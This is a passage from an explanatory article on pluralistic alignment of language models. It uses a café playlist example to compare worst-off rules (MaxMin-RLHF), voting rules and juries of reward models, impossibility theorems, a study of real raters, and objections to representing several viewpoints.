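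| *α* | Song A | Song C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.675 | 0.55 | A |
| 1 | 0.636 | 0.55 | A |
| 3 | 0.569 | 0.55 | A |
| 4 | 0.545 | 0.55 | C |
| No limit | 0.45 | 0.55 | C |

The owner cannot determine the right *α* from data, because *α* expresses how much the owner cares about inequality. The ratings also have to mean the same thing for different people. If one listener rates every song a full point lower than everybody else, that person is always the worst off, and applying the worst-off rule to individuals would mean always playing that person's favourite.

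Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the worst-off rule to language models. Their method works as follows:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each group that the developers expect to find.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its own annotators, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
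4. In each round of training the language model, find the group with the lowest average reward and adjust the model to raise it.

They also prove, under some assumptions about the reward models, that a model trained on one pooled reward must fall short of the best result possible for a group. The minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. To illustrate this, they used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

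| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even at 2:1, the pooled model predicted the minority's choices no better than a coin toss.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained language models and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's on 50 prompts, using each group's preferences. In three pairs of groups, the MaxMin model's win rate with the minority was 10 to 15 points higher than a model's trained on pooled data with a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority. But training on pooled data with equal amounts from both groups achieved more than two thirds of that gain in two of the three pairs. A developer who can already identify the groups might therefore get much of the benefit by balancing the data.

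In a smaller experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The MaxMin model wrote reviews that were both positive and short, which shows that pooled training had neglected the minority unnecessarily. The experiment didn't test what happens when two groups want incompatible things, as with Song A. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

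### Voting and juries

A voting rule uses only each person's ranking, so it avoids comparing one person's 0.8 with another's. The choice of rule still matters. Suppose an eleventh listener joins the ten and also rates Song A 0.8, Song B 0 and Song C 0.1. Six listeners now rank the songs A, C, B, and five rank them C, B, A.

| Rule | What counts | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First choices | A, by 6 to 5 |
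| Instant runoff | First choices, after eliminating the weakest songs and transferring their votes | A, by 6 to 5 |
| Copeland | Head-to-head wins | A, with two |
| Borda | Average share of votes against the other songs | C, by 0.73 to 0.55 |
| Mean rating | Average reward | C, by 0.10 to 0.07 |
| Worst-off group | Lowest group's reward | C, by 0.1 to -0.8 |

Under the first three rules, a bare majority gets its favourite, however much everyone else hates it. Song C wins under the Borda count, which pooled reward models approximately follow, because nobody ranks it last.

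Freedman proposes making this choice openly, with a jury of personal reward models, each built from a few weights on shared scoring functions. A language model generates several candidate answers, every juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Anybody with access to the separate ballots can check how each juror ranked the answers, which isn't possible with a pooled score.

Freedman mainly uses instant runoff because adding near-copies of an option doesn't change the result. Language models often produce several similar answers, which can split the vote. If the café adds a remix of Song A and the six fans divide equally between the two versions, Song C wins under plurality with 5 votes to 3 for each version. Under instant runoff, one version is eliminated and its votes go to the other, which then beats Song C.

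The experiment used simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Freedman chose how much each century's people cared about six moral concerns, including equality, authority and purity. Juries of 30 then chose answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Four voting rules (plurality, Borda, instant runoff and Copeland) agreed in seven of nine cases when all jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when the jury was mixed.

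On gender equality and marriage, the two mixed cases where the voting rules disagreed, plurality and instant runoff usually produced the 16th-century jury's answer, while Borda and Copeland usually produced the 20th-century jury's. The people from the 20th century held views between those of the other two groups, so their answer was a natural compromise. The result also depended on which jurors were drawn. On marriage, the most common winner under instant runoff won in only 41% of the mixed juries.

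Freedman set the simulated values by hand, so the experiment shows that voting rules can matter, but not how often they would matter with real people.

The third part of the proposal keeps the jury up to date. Developers periodically recruit new people, fit only their weights and retire the longest-serving jurors. If a population's values shift by at most *δ* between rounds and the jury includes people from the last *ω* rounds, outdated jurors add an error of at most (*ω* - 1)*δ*/2, or 2*δ* with five rounds. Keeping more rounds makes the jury larger but more outdated. For music, where tastes can change within a year, keeping few rounds would make sense.

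### What no voting rule can do

Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect way of combining rankings. An and Du summarise it as a conflict between natural requirements of fairness and rationality once there are at least three options. In its usual form, the requirements are that:

- the rule always produces a consistent ranking, whatever people's own rankings are;
- if everybody prefers X to Y, so does the group;
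- the group's order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two;
- no single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count fails the third requirement, which is why a change in the ratings of Song C could reverse the order of A and B. Majority votes on each pair meet that requirement but fail the first, because they can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers voting rules that involve no chance, have no dictator and allow any of three or more options to win. Under every such rule, there is some situation in which a person can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Under Borda, for example, the six fans of Song A could make it win by pretending to prefer B to C.

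Ratings avoid Arrow's theorem because they contain more information than a ranking, but this helps only if different people's numbers are comparable. The theorems also don't establish how often a rule fails. An and Du point out that failures may be rare or common, depending on people's actual preferences. They leave open who should choose which requirements to give up.

Cheating the voting rule is a small problem for music. Few people would study a café's voting rule in order to cheat it, and the worst result is that customers hear dull music for an afternoon. People who want a chatbot to favour their side of a political question have much more reason to try.

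### An experiment with real raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how choices about feedback affect a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Each response had an average of 3.1 raters, who gave different scores in about 85% of cases.

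The team then trained seven models of between 1 and 14 billion parameters on different versions of the data, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the models' answers. Training on women's ratings led to slightly less toxic answers than training on men's (a difference of 0.035). Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White raters' ratings than on Black raters'. Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal (Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44), so a model trained on women's ratings still learns from people who disagree with each other.

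The technical choices had larger effects. The table shows the change in toxicity compared with the same models before training.

| Choice | Version | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five points | -0.242 |
| | Three points | -0.225 |
| | Two points | -0.198 |
| Handling of disagreement | Keep every rating | -0.242 |
| | Average the ratings | -0.229 |
| | Majority vote | -0.158 |
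| | One rater's answer | -0.146 |
| | Only unanimous items | -0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting, and conclude that disagreement is a useful signal. But in their results, averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also hides who disagreed. Majority voting may therefore do worse mainly because it loses the strength of people's judgements, rather than the disagreement itself.

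The amount of data differed too. Keeping every rating gave the models 5,475 examples, while averaging gave them 1,761. Only about 15% of the responses had unanimous ratings, so the last row of the table may mostly show the effect of training on a few hundred examples. The two-point scale also left out neutral ratings.

The final comparison was between two training methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. GRPO has the model write several answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When models were trained to reduce toxicity and raise emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO lowered toxicity by only 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by only 0.029. DPO trained on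 toxicity alone lowered it by 0.243, so adding the emotional awareness goal made the reduction in toxicity smaller.

These figures are one AI model's ratings of how toxic the answers were. They don't measure pluralism directly, because they don't show whether women, conservatives or Black users felt better served. A researcher could test this more directly with music by training a model on one group's ratings of felt pleasantness and then asking members of each group to rate the songs it recommends.

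### Acceptable answers that lose

Many questions have several answers that most people would accept. *Hidden Consensus* gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. Either date can be a sensible answer.

The researchers looked for such cases by having 20 Malaysians judge AI answers to 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers had majority support. A developer who trained a model to give only the most popular answer would discard the other answers that most raters accepted.

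Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each judgement had been an independent random draw with that chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The observed 79% therefore doesn't show that the losing answers represented distinct cultural viewpoints. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that. For example, one losing answer interpreted a village proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult.

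The practical point still holds, because an answer that most people accept is worth keeping whatever their reasons. Asking people which answers they find acceptable can identify such answers, but the relative scores of an ordinary reward model can't. If listeners accept any song they don't find unpleasant, all ten would accept Songs B and C, and five would accept A. The café could then alternate between B and C without bothering anyone.

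### Objections to pluralism

One objection is that pluralism preserves errors. If three of ten annotators misread a question, an Overton answer might present their mistake as a viewpoint. Xu and colleagues reply that error explains only part of the disagreement. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error. They admit that it is still difficult to tell error from genuine disagreement, even when annotators explain their choices. A few misclicks do little damage in music, but the objection is much stronger for medical advice, where giving a refuted treatment equal space could hurt somebody. The definition of Overton pluralism helps by reserving multiple answers for questions that the evidence doesn't settle, but somebody still has to decide which questions those are.

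Some views arguably shouldn't be represented even when people sincerely hold them. A distributional system would repeat a hateful opinion as often as the population expresses it, and a steerable one could adopt it on request. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting both to a range of reasonable views. This is sensible, but pluralism can't itself determine which views are reasonable, and the choice may be subjective or arbitrary. The problem hardly arises when people disagree about whether a song is pleasant, since neither side's answer harms the other. It can arise from the content of a song, for example if it celebrates an armed group.

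Proportional answers also seem arbitrary to the person asking. Somebody who asks twice about Song A might be told first that it is very pleasant and then that it is very unpleasant. Distributional pluralism is more useful for simulating a population, such as testing a survey before paying for real respondents. A chatbot can report that listeners are evenly split, which is an Overton answer with the proportions added. A long playlist, unlike a single answer, can give each camp its share of the songs. Randomness is harder to defend in decisions about individuals. If moderators are evenly split on a type of post, removing every second one would treat posts of the same type differently.

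Xu and colleagues recommend preserving disagreement in the reasoning behind decisions that have to bind everybody. Courts do this by publishing dissenting opinions alongside their rulings. A moderation system could likewise remove a post and record the arguments for keeping it. The post would still be gone, but the person who wrote it could use those arguments in an appeal.

The hardest objection to answer is that somebody must still choose the population. A personal music service can mostly avoid the choice by considering one listener at a time, and a café can use its customers. If critics of Song A make up half the raters but 70% of the customers, the owner can reweight the ratings to match, which lowers the song's average from 0 to -0.32. For preference data, Xu and colleagues likewise recommend defining the target population, recruiting by quota and correcting the remaining imbalance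 with weights.

These techniques work only after someone has decided whom the system should represent, and on political questions that decision can determine the answer. *Hidden Consensus* cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about privileges for the Bumiputera, a category that includes Malays and indigenous peoples. Nationally, 49% supported keeping the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. But 73% of young Malays supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. A chatbot designed to reflect "local opinion" would answer differently depending on which group its developer had in mind.
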